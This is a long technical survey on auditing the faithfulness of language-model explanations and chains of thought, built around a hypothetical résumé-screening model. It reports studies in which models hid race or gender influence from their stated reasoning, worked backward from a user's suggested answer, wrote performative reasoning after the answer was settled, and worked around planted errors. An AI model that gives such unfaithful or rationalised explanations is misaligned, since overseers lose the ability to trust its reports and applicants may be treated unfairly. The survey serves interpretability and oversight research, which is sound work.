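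Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias at first, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, with no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

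One of these résumés described a long career in military IT. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the core skills were transferable despite the government background and poor formatting, and it recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, the model listed the same strengths and weaknesses but wrote that he might not be in the top tier, and it rejected him.

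To find out whether internal representations of race and gender caused the bias, the researchers edited the activations of four open models. They computed a difference of means for the two groups in a set of synthetic prompts, rescaled it, and used it as a direction u of length 1. They then set every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups' average values along that direction:

v_new = v − (v · u − b)u

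If résumés with male names averaged 5 along the gender direction and those with female names averaged 1, the edit would set every activation to 3 along that direction, the midpoint. An exchange would instead give each applicant a value from another applicant. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every token and in every layer, which reduced the bias to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under 1. Although the directions came from a different dataset, the edit also reduced a bias based on college affiliation, such as membership in a Howard or Georgetown University alumni group. This suggests that the race direction represented more than particular names.

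The edit also lowered scores on MMLU's exam questions, by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts in acceptance rate mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have changed something else that affected this model's decisions. If it had only brought the two groups' rates together at some point between them, the overall rate could have moved by at most half the original gap. The largest gap they report for any single combination of model, company and instruction is 15 points, which would limit the shift to 7.5 points, but the actual shift was 13.5.

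The study is also only a partial version of the audit. Karvonen and Marks looked for omissions in the reasoning of commercial models but edited the activations of open ones, so they did not show an omission and its internal cause in the same model. They measured the edit's effect on decisions but not on explanations.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, ran a test closer to the three exchanges. They used DAS to find a race subspace in small Gemma and Llama models that made university admissions and hiring decisions, then compared exchanging this subspace with exchanging the full activation and with a random exchange. For Gemma's admissions decisions, exchanging the race subspace gave the predicted output most often and the random exchange least often, at every university. In hiring, the race subspace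 did best for many roles, but for others the full or random exchange did better. An auditor should therefore report results for each job, because the subspace can do well on average but no better than the random exchange for some jobs.

Nguyen and Tan also used the subspace to reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks report that this removed about half of the bias but generalised poorly to other prompt templates. An auditor who changes the template should retest the subspace before interpreting new exchanges.

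### Scoring explanations against internal states

The three exchanges test one suspected factor at a time. Other researchers have tried to score an explanation without first choosing a rival.

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) tested whether the same parts of a model matter for its answer and for its explanation. They replaced key words in a question so that the answer changed, then restored the original activations one layer and token position at a time. They mapped how much each restoration changed the probability of the original answer, and made a second map for the original explanation. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 when the patterns match and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

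Instruction-trained Gemma-2 models mostly scored higher than the corresponding base models. On common-sense questions, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.39 with instruction training and 0.18 without it. But matching maps only show that the answer and the explanation depend on the same places. In one example, the question was whether two girls in a room with blue curtains could be in a room with red curtains. A model correctly answered no, but wrongly explained that the sentence did not mention the curtains' colour. The explanation still scored 0.74. A screening model that used an applicant's name both to reject the applicant and to choose a convincing excuse could also get a high score.

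In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) use another language model to extract the concepts that an explanation cites, then check each concept against the tested model's internals. The score is the share of cited concepts that pass.

In one task, the model must name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. If its explanation mentions Ingmar Bergman, the researchers use a tool that translates activations into words to look for a representation of him in its activations. They found the person or thing named in the explanation in 69 percent of the cases where Gemma-2-27B answered this kind of question correctly, and in 51 percent for Mistral-7B. As with any probe, finding a concept this way doesn't show that the model used it.

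For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues do intervene, subtracting a concept's direction from the activations at increasing strengths and checking whether the probability of the model's chosen category changes. As published, the formula counts a concept only if removing it makes that category more likely. This looks like a sign error, so an auditor should check it before reusing the method. Larger models did not consistently score higher. On correctly classified news articles, the Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 55, 96 and 74 percent, respectively.

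A more serious limitation for auditing is that the score covers only the concepts an explanation mentions. If the screening model uses both experience and the name but cites only experience, its explanation scores 100 percent. The method can detect a cited factor that had no effect, but the auditor still has to test for factors the explanation omits.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares a model's internal state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after a chain of thought. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split both states into sparse autoencoder features and removed the features active in both. This lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when it changed the internal state by the same amount. The degree of overlap barely predicted how much removing the shared features affected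 the answer. Examples with above-median overlap had an above-median causal effect only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

An auditor therefore can't treat similar internal states as evidence that a written reason is faithful. Even a large causal effect would not be enough, because the measure does not depend on what the chain of thought says. Wang and colleagues compared the important shared features with the written reasoning in individual cases and found that the reasoning did not always mention those features.

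Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, traced an influence that models rarely acknowledged. They asked two models whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong, with and without the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." Adding it lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent in a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They searched 500 responses from each model and found that 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's explicitly acknowledged the suggestion, although the search may have missed some.

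Im and colleagues then held the text of a response fixed and measured how the suggestion changed the model's probabilities for each next token. To find promising locations, they trained a small network to reproduce these changes by editing activations. The locations it identified were mostly in the final question and in "filler" tokens, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. They tested these locations by exchanging the original model's activations there between runs with and without the suggestion. The exchange recovered 16.2 percent of the suggestion's effect in Gemma and 19.3 percent in DeepSeek. Across the sets of positions they tested, exchanging activations recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the effect as exchanging them at the same number of random tokens.

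These positions clearly carry some of the suggestion's influence, but most of the effect remained unexplained. The result also suggests that an auditor should exchange activations at other positions besides the applicant's name and words about experience, because by the time the model decides, it may carry that information at a comma or a line break.

### When an exchange changes little

An exchange can change few decisions even when the variable matters, because the model may carry the same information by several routes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains why the direction of the exchange can then determine the result. It compares copying a value out of a run that shows an effect with copying it into a run that does not.

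Suppose the screening model gives a résumé a rejection score of 4 with name A and 0 with name B. Information about the name reaches the decision by two routes, and the auditor exchanges it on only one of them. The table shows the scores for two possible models, again with invented numbers.

| Run | Either route is enough to cause rejection | Rejection requires both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Name A, unaltered | 4 | 4 |
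| Name B, unaltered | 0 | 0 |
| Name A, with one route copied from B | 4 | 0 |
| Name B, with one route copied from A | 4 | 0 |

If either route alone is enough to cause rejection, copying B's value into A's run changes nothing, because the other route still carries name A, but copying A's value into B's run produces the full effect. If rejection requires both routes, the results are reversed. An auditor who ran the exchange in only one direction could therefore conclude that the route has no effect or that it accounts for the whole effect.

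The difference between the two measurements is an interaction effect:

interaction = Y(A) − Y(A with B's value) − Y(B with A's value) + Y(B)

Here Y is the rejection score. The interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 when either route alone is enough to cause rejection, and 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 when rejection requires both. If the interaction is zero, the exchange has the same effect in both directions.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found large interactions in GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Copying one attention head's output into a run on an altered sentence raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.575. Replacing that head's output in the original run lowered the preference by only 0.294. The head ranked first in importance among the model's 144 heads on the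 first measurement and twelfth on the second.

Interactions also make it risky to add up separate effects. Replacing the outputs of 26 heads known to be important for this task lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the 26 were intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the 26 were replaced. For the same reason, the 19.3 percent that Im and colleagues recovered isn't a fixed share of the suggestion's influence, and exchanging the remaining positions might not recover the other 80.7 percent.

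An auditor can look for interactions by using each applicant as both base and source. In the worked example, the experience exchange gave rejected applicants enough experience. The reverse exchange would give "too little experience" to applicants the model had advanced. If the model then rejected many of them, experience would matter even though the original exchange changed few decisions.

The auditor can also exchange both factors at once. In the worked example, at least 126 of the 200 applicants stayed rejected when either factor was exchanged alone. If many of them advanced when both were exchanged together, experience would matter for them after all.

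Using résumés that differ only in the name should make interactions smaller. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that an interaction depends on how much the exchanged part and the rest of the model's state differ between the two runs, and on how non-linear the later computation is. When two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. In a task with larger differences, the correlation was 0.509. But a test on very similar inputs can miss parts of the model that only matter when the inputs differ more, so a small interaction doesn't guarantee the auditor has found every route.

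### Repeated and adaptive testing

The intervals in the worked example are valid only if the auditor decided on 200 pairs in advance and analysed them once. An auditor who checks the results after every 20 pairs and stops when the name seems to matter has many opportunities to stop on a chance result. Testing many subspaces creates a similar problem. If an auditor runs independent tests on 40 subspaces that have no effect, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent.

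*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods designed for these situations. For a single planned analysis of n exchanges, a simple interval extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) on either side of the observed rate, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. With 200 exchanges and δ = 0.05, that is about 10 percentage points. This interval is wider than the Wilson interval because it holds for any score between 0 and 1, not just yes-or-no outcomes.

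An auditor who wants to check the results repeatedly can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true rate. The simplest version divides the allowed error among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²). At 200 pairs, the interval extends 19 points on either side of the measured rate. For the difference between two exchanges on the same applicant, which can be −1, 0 or 1, it extends 38 points on either side, so the interval around the 27-point difference between the name exchange and the control would no longer exclude zero. If the difference stayed at 27 points, the auditor would need about 450 pairs to exclude zero.

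Asiaee also uses confidence sequences that become narrower when results vary little. In tests on GPT-2 small, 13 attention heads together accounted for at least 90 percent of a behaviour. Establishing this took 1,875 runs with the simple method and 102 with the narrower sequences. For a search over many layers or subspaces, Asiaee's simplest correction divides the allowed error by the number of candidates, so with 40 candidates and an overall limit of 5 percent, each test is allowed 0.125 percent. Testing only the chosen subspace on new applicants, as with DAS, makes this correction unnecessary.

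Adaptive testing can also change what the average measures. Suppose 10 percent of the planned source names suggest a particular group, and exchanges from those names change 60 percent of decisions, compared with 20 percent for other names. The rate for the planned mix is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20, or 24 percent. If early results lead the auditor to draw half of the source names from that group, the simple average rises to 40 percent, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

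Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by its planned probability divided by the probability the auditor actually used. Results from the oversampled group get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the others get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is again 24 percent. The auditor must also draw some exchanges from the original plan to prevent extremely large weights. In Asiaee's experiments with a small image classifier, targeting likely failures did not save runs overall. Showing that a simplified model had low fidelity took a median of 118 runs with the better-performing targeted method and 88 with random sampling.

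The guarantee applies only to the kind of exchange the auditor specifies. One simplified version of the image classifier matched the original in 99 percent of tests when each internal value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but in only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. So for the screening model, the auditor should report which applicants, names and jobs the test covered, and how strong the exchanges were. Statistical precision doesn't help if the subspace carries the wrong variable, such as résumé length instead of experience.

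## Testing reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought complicates the exchange test because, unlike an explanation written after the answer, it can influence the answer. Suppose the screening model reasons about each applicant before deciding, and exchanging the name changes a decision. The name may have affected the decision directly, or it may have changed what the model wrote about the applicant, which then changed the decision. The auditor has to find out both whether the written steps affected the answer and whether they describe its causes correctly.

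### Two routes from question to answer

Information from the question can reach the answer by two routes:

- Through the text: question → written reasoning → answer
- Around the text: question → answer

An auditor can separate the effects of the prompt and the reasoning by combining the prompt from one run with the reasoning from another. In this invented example, a positive score means "advance", and the two prompts differ only in the applicant's name.

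| Name in the prompt | Reasoning placed after the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Written for A | −2 |
| B | Written for A | −1 |
| A | Written for B | +1 |
| B | Written for B | +2 |

Changing the name but keeping the reasoning raises the score by 1 point. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) calls such a quantity the direct effect, the part of an effect that bypasses the variables in between, which here means the written reasoning. Changing the reasoning but keeping the name raises the score by 3 points, which is the part of the effect that passes through the reasoning. Changing both raises the score by 4 points, the total effect.

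The auditor should measure the direct and indirect effects separately instead of calculating one from the other. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect, and warns that the two then add up to the total by definition, so their sum can't confirm anything. If separately measured effects don't add up to the total, the two routes interact.

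In the example, three quarters of the name's effect passes through the reasoning. As with an unmentioned hint, this can happen even if the reasoning never mentions the name, because the model could write more critically about applicant A.

The model's internal state can change even when the text of the reasoning is held fixed. The model can draw on the prompt at every word of the reasoning, so the activations there may carry the name. In the table's swap, this hidden information counts as part of the route around the text. To block it, the auditor can also hold the activations at the reasoning's positions at their original values.

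In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran models with and without a chain of thought, then copied activations from the run without one into the positions of the written reasoning in the other run. They measured how much this lowered the log-probability of a reference answer, then repeated the test at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. Their index is the difference between the two drops divided by their sum. If the drops are 3 and 1, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

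On general-knowledge questions, the index averaged 0.082 across the layers of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. The models may still have used their reasoning, because an average over all layers can hide a strong effect in a few of them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also point out that early layers may move information from the reasoning to other positions, so an exchange in a later layer would miss it.

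### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasoning, an auditor may be able to find that answer in the model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each model and task, their probe was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers.

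They also tested how the written reasoning affects the answer by replacing it in 50 correct responses per model and task, once with an ellipsis and once with a slightly edited copy that implied the wrong answer. The table shows the range across the five models. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Probe score before any reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
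|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach it. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of their answers, so a model can still change an answer it formed early.

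Cox and colleagues take the removal results as direct evidence that the models had already decided. But a model could also work out the answer from the question only when it has to respond, after the ellipsis. This may have happened in logical deduction, where the probe predicted the answers poorly but removing the reasoning changed few of them.

To test whether the early direction affects the answer, the researchers took questions the models had answered correctly and added multiples of the direction to the activations at every generated token, pushing the models towards the wrong answer. This flipped more answers than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length. The random direction also flipped many answers, and its flip rate approached 50 percent at high strengths, as expected if a model were guessing between two options.

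The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a model pushed towards "yes" wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In another, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind flipped answers and classified a random sample of 200 twice.

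| Reasoning behind the flipped answer | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation: a false premise supports the answer. | 23.5% | 20.5% |
| Non-entailment: the premises are true, but the answer doesn't follow. | 20% | 17.5% |
| Hallucination: a premise is false and the answer doesn't follow. | 54% | 61% |
| Judged sound, although the answer was wrong | 2.5% | 1% |

The two passes agreed on 81.5 percent of the sample. The share of hallucinations grew with the strength of the steering, and the sample covers all strengths, so the large share partly reflects damage to the models.

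The non-entailment cases suggest that some of the effect did not pass through the written reasoning, because the written premises still supported the original answer. However, the researchers also steered the tokens that state the answer, so the steering may have changed the final choice of "yes" or "no" rather than an earlier decision. The researchers suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. A stricter test would alter only the activations before the reasoning, once with the original reasoning held fixed and once with the model free to write its own.

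The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than the random baseline did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning.

Other reasoning models have been easier to steer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. A probe predicted this choice with a score above 0.9 before the models had written any reasoning. Steering at the highest strength reversed between 11 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model, the test and whether the steering pushed toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices.

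In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because its design, which sends each token through a selection of subnetworks, requires a different technique. The weak result for that model may therefore be partly due to the method.

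For the screening model, a successful probe would show only that "reject" was predictable before the reasoning began. To find out why, the auditor would still need to swap the experience and name information in the prompt and see which swap changes the early decision.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also describes a case where the written steps led to the answer but misrepresented where they came from. The model had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, a calculation it can't do directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4.

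The researchers traced the features that contributed to "0.8" and found that the model had worked backward. It combined the suggested 4 with the 5 it was about to multiply by, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 would look like a reasonable approximation to anyone checking the reasoning.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the groups of features involved. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8, and suppressing those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" made a response beginning with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. If the user had suggested 3, working backward would give a cosine of 0.6.

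They contrasted this with a calculation the model could do, the square root of 0.64. The features showed the model computing the square root of 64. It kept giving the correct result when the user suggested a different one, although its reasoning sometimes included doubts.

An auditor who tested only whether the text affected the answer could have judged the cosine reasoning faithful, since multiplying 0.8 by 5 does give 4. The unfaithful part was where the 0.8 came from. Similarly, the screening model might write "this applicant's experience is weak" because it is already likely to reject the applicant, and that sentence might then lead to the rejection. The auditor therefore has to test the causes of the important steps as well as their effects.

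The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find in this example, but an auditor may not have one. Their method also did not explain why the model used the suggestion.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A model may also reach its answer partway through the text and keep writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two large reasoning models, and tried to predict the final answer at successive points in the reasoning in three ways:

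- They trained a probe on the activations up to that point.
- They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
- They gave the text so far to another language model and asked whether it indicated a final answer.

If the probe or the forced answer predicts the model's final answer long before a reader of the text can, the text does not reveal what the model has already settled on. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe was over 90 percent confident in the final answer from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

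The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as it developed inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, where most questions test recall, but only 0.012 on the harder science questions in GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. Performative reasoning therefore depends on how hard the question is as well as on the model.

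Some of the apparent hesitation reflected real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often per step in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90 percent throughout as it did in other responses. But individual instances of reconsidering or backtracking did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

In its web summary of *Reasoning Theater*, the interpretability company Goodfire stresses that "performative" does not mean deceptive. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it shows a reader when the model reached them. Goodfire reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once a probe reached 95 percent confidence saved 67.7 percent of tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7 percent of the model's accuracy. The small loss could come from probe errors or from answers that more reasoning would have corrected.

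Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked nine open models step by step on seven sets of questions. They converted the activations at each step into word probabilities, counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 30 percent, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0 percent were steps where the model kept writing while its commitment hardly changed.

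This measure tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model commits to a wrong one. It also shows timing rather than cause, because a step could be a useful check that happens to confirm the answer. Li and colleagues therefore ran two tests on the text itself:

- They cut the reasoning at one of these steps and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step.
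- They kept the reasoning intact but replaced the words of one such step with words from another question's reasoning. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points.

On average, then, the answer did not depend on these steps, but the result varied by task. In the cutting test, the advantage over a nearby cut was 8 points for logical deduction and disappeared for competition mathematics and graduate-level science. On one set of logic puzzles, replacing the words of a supposedly empty step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. An auditor should therefore run the test on the decisions under audit, since the screening model's reasoning might affect its answer on a complicated application but not on a simple one.

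The researchers also removed the direction for the answer's first token from the activations. The effect was largest for a 32-billion-parameter model on planning puzzles, where the removal changed whether the answer was correct on 55 percent of 20 questions. Part of this effect was probably damage to the model's output, since some of the altered responses broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word, and the researchers reported results at the intervention strength that most affected the answer's probability.

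### A model that works around the intervention

All these tests assume that a model treats altered reasoning as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found evidence against this in a task simple enough to check every step. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to add two three-digit numbers and put its reasoning into a standard form, with 256 different pairs of numbers. For 111 + 435, the main steps were:

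111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

The researchers changed one number and looked at what the model wrote next. For example, they changed the second "511" to "611", so that the text read "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =". If the model adds 611 and 30, it should write 641. If it writes 541, the altered number did not determine the result.

Across five steps, the model gave the result that followed from the altered number an average of 39.3 percent of the time. For the step in the example, the rate was 21.1 percent. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the calculation often depended little on the written steps.

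The researchers then let the model continue freely after an error. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did after the error | Human labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
| It pointed out the error and corrected it. | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| It carried the error through to a wrong answer. | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| It added a step that led back to the right answer, without first mentioning the error. | 10.0% | 15.7% |
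| It reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway. | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one case, the researchers changed 175 to 500 in 252 + 175, and the model continued "252 + 500 − 325", which gives the correct 427. This looks like reasoning constructed to reach an answer the model had already computed. An explicit correction is harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the step or just compared it with an answer it already had.

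These results undermine a common test, which plants an error in the model's reasoning and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the final answer stays the same. The test can't distinguish a model that corrects the error from one that ignores its reasoning, because both keep the original answer. Kang and colleagues add that what the model writes next shows how it behaves after an error, which may differ from how it would have used the original text.

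They next tested whether the model changes its method in response to the altered number. They swapped the activation for that number at one layer at a time, leaving the text unchanged. Swaps in roughly layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while earlier and later swaps mostly produced the original one. Late swaps may fail because the model has already used the number. The failure of early swaps suggests that the first few layers detect a conflict between the number and the surrounding text, and that later layers then rely on the number less.

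The final experiment tested this explanation using the model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The researchers recorded these patterns from 20 other additions with no altered numbers. They then changed a number in each of the original 256 problems and forced the model to use the recorded patterns. As a control, they used patterns recorded from additions with an altered number.

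| Attention pattern | Altered number determined the result |
|---|---|
| The model's own, free to respond to the change | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs with an altered number | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs with no altered number | 73.3% |

The control matters because forcing any attention pattern on a model could disrupt it. Only the patterns from unaltered runs made the model use the new number more often. The model probably relies on this step normally but draws on other information when the step looks wrong. If so, the low rate in the original test was partly an effect of the test itself.

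This is a serious problem for an auditor, because an unchanged answer could mean either that the model never used the written step or that the intervention made it stop using the step. The evidence comes mainly from one small model doing addition. Results depended on the layer in a similar way with a different prompt, but a small DeepSeek model followed altered steps much more often.

### Designs that reduce the problem

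The simplest improvement is to avoid creating a contradiction. In the addition example, "511" appears twice in a row. Changing only the first copy altered the next result in 9.4 percent of cases, and changing only the second did so in 21.1 percent. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies to the same wrong number, the next result changed accordingly every time. The two copies agree in ordinary reasoning, so this result is probably closer to the model's normal behaviour. Similarly, changing only the last copy of the sum never affected the final answer, but changing the last two copies affected it in 99.2 percent of cases.

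If the screening model's reasoning mentions "eight months of experience" three times, the auditor should change all three mentions. The model could still detect a conflict with the résumé, which lists eight months. The auditor can change the résumé as well in a separate run, but then either the résumé or the edited reasoning could affect the answer.

The auditor could also replace the whole chain of thought with another one the model wrote itself. The model would reason about the same résumé many times, and the auditor would choose versions that lean towards different decisions. None of these versions contains a planted error for the model to correct. The auditor would remove the final decision from each one, then check whether the remaining reasoning changes the answer. Boppana and colleagues warn that generating many alternatives takes a lot of compute for large models with long chains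 of thought.

An auditor who exchanges activations should test a range of layers rather than one chosen arbitrarily. This can reveal a pattern like the one in GPT-OSS-20B, where an exchange at an early layer would have suggested that the step was unimportant. The auditor should also let the model continue after each exchange and report separately how often the model flags an error.

Freezing attention can directly test whether the model is working around an exchange, if the auditor includes the control with patterns from altered runs. But it does not exactly recover the model's normal behaviour. When the researchers froze attention at the step that copies the final sum, the model used the altered number less often than with its attention free. At another step, it often wrote numbers that matched neither prediction. The 73.3 percent figure therefore does not measure how often the model uses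 that step in ordinary reasoning. Forcing attention onto an altered number could also cause the opposite error, by making the model use information it would normally ignore.

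## Detecting interventions that work through pathways the model does not normally use

Exchanging a subspace can produce the decision a hypothesis predicts by making the model compute in a way it never does on ordinary inputs. In that case, the result shows that the subspace can control the decision during an experiment, but not how the model normally decides. For example, an auditor might find that exchanging the name subspace changes many of a screening model's decisions, and wrongly conclude that names affect its decisions about real applicants.

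### How an unused number can change the answer

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 when an applicant has too little experience and 1 when they have enough, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every ordinary résumé, but later layers would turn a positive value into "advance" and a negative one into "reject". The model makes its decisions through a different pathway.

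The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). The auditor replaces the base's component along the unit vector r = (0.71, 0.71) with the source's. The source minus the base is (2, 0), and its dot product with r is about 1.41, so its projection onto r is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 1). The second number is positive, so the model answers "advance", as the hypothesis predicted. Swapping the base and source gives (0, −1), and the model answers "reject". The auditor would measure an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent at a location that plays no part in the model's decisions.

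Exchanging only the first number would have no effect because nothing uses it, and exchanging only the second would have no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation would also leave the second number at 0. The diagonal exchange works because it converts a difference in the first number into a change in the second. DAS searches for directions whose exchange produces the predicted output, so it can find the diagonal direction.

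Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem and called it an interpretability illusion. They built a small network that has both a misleading direction and a real route. For an input x, the network computes the three numbers (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is always x. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing the base's third number, which is the real route, with the source's gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Replacing the base's component along the diagonal of the first two numbers with the source's gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The output alone can't show which replacement used the real route.

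### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for misleading directions in GPT-2 small. They used the same task as Vaidvanathan and colleagues, in which a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and the model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier research suggested that the model records whether the repeated name came first or second, and found no significant contribution from the multilayer perceptron in layer 8.

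A multilayer perceptron's hidden layer can contain many misleading directions. This one has 3,072 hidden dimensions and 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much each exchange reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name. At 100 percent, the model would on average have no preference, and above that it would prefer the wrong name.

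| What they exchanged | Multilayer perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the unused part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the multilayer perceptron, intervening along the DAS direction reduced the preference substantially, although exchanging the whole activation slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the unused part made little difference. The residual stream comparison is less exact because Makelov and colleagues counted as unused whatever three important attention heads did not read, and other components might still read it.

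They concluded that the direction in the residual stream was genuine and recommended searching there. Every update to a token position is added to the residual stream, so earlier components cannot bypass an exchange at that position. They expect a misleading direction in most multilayer perceptrons that lie between two components communicating the same information, and they found one even after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers.

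### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, defended it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the unused part of a direction is a bad test because it can reject a direction the model really uses. Their example is the third number in the small network, which the network does use to produce its output. Part of this direction has no effect on the output, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that exchanging values along this remaining direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

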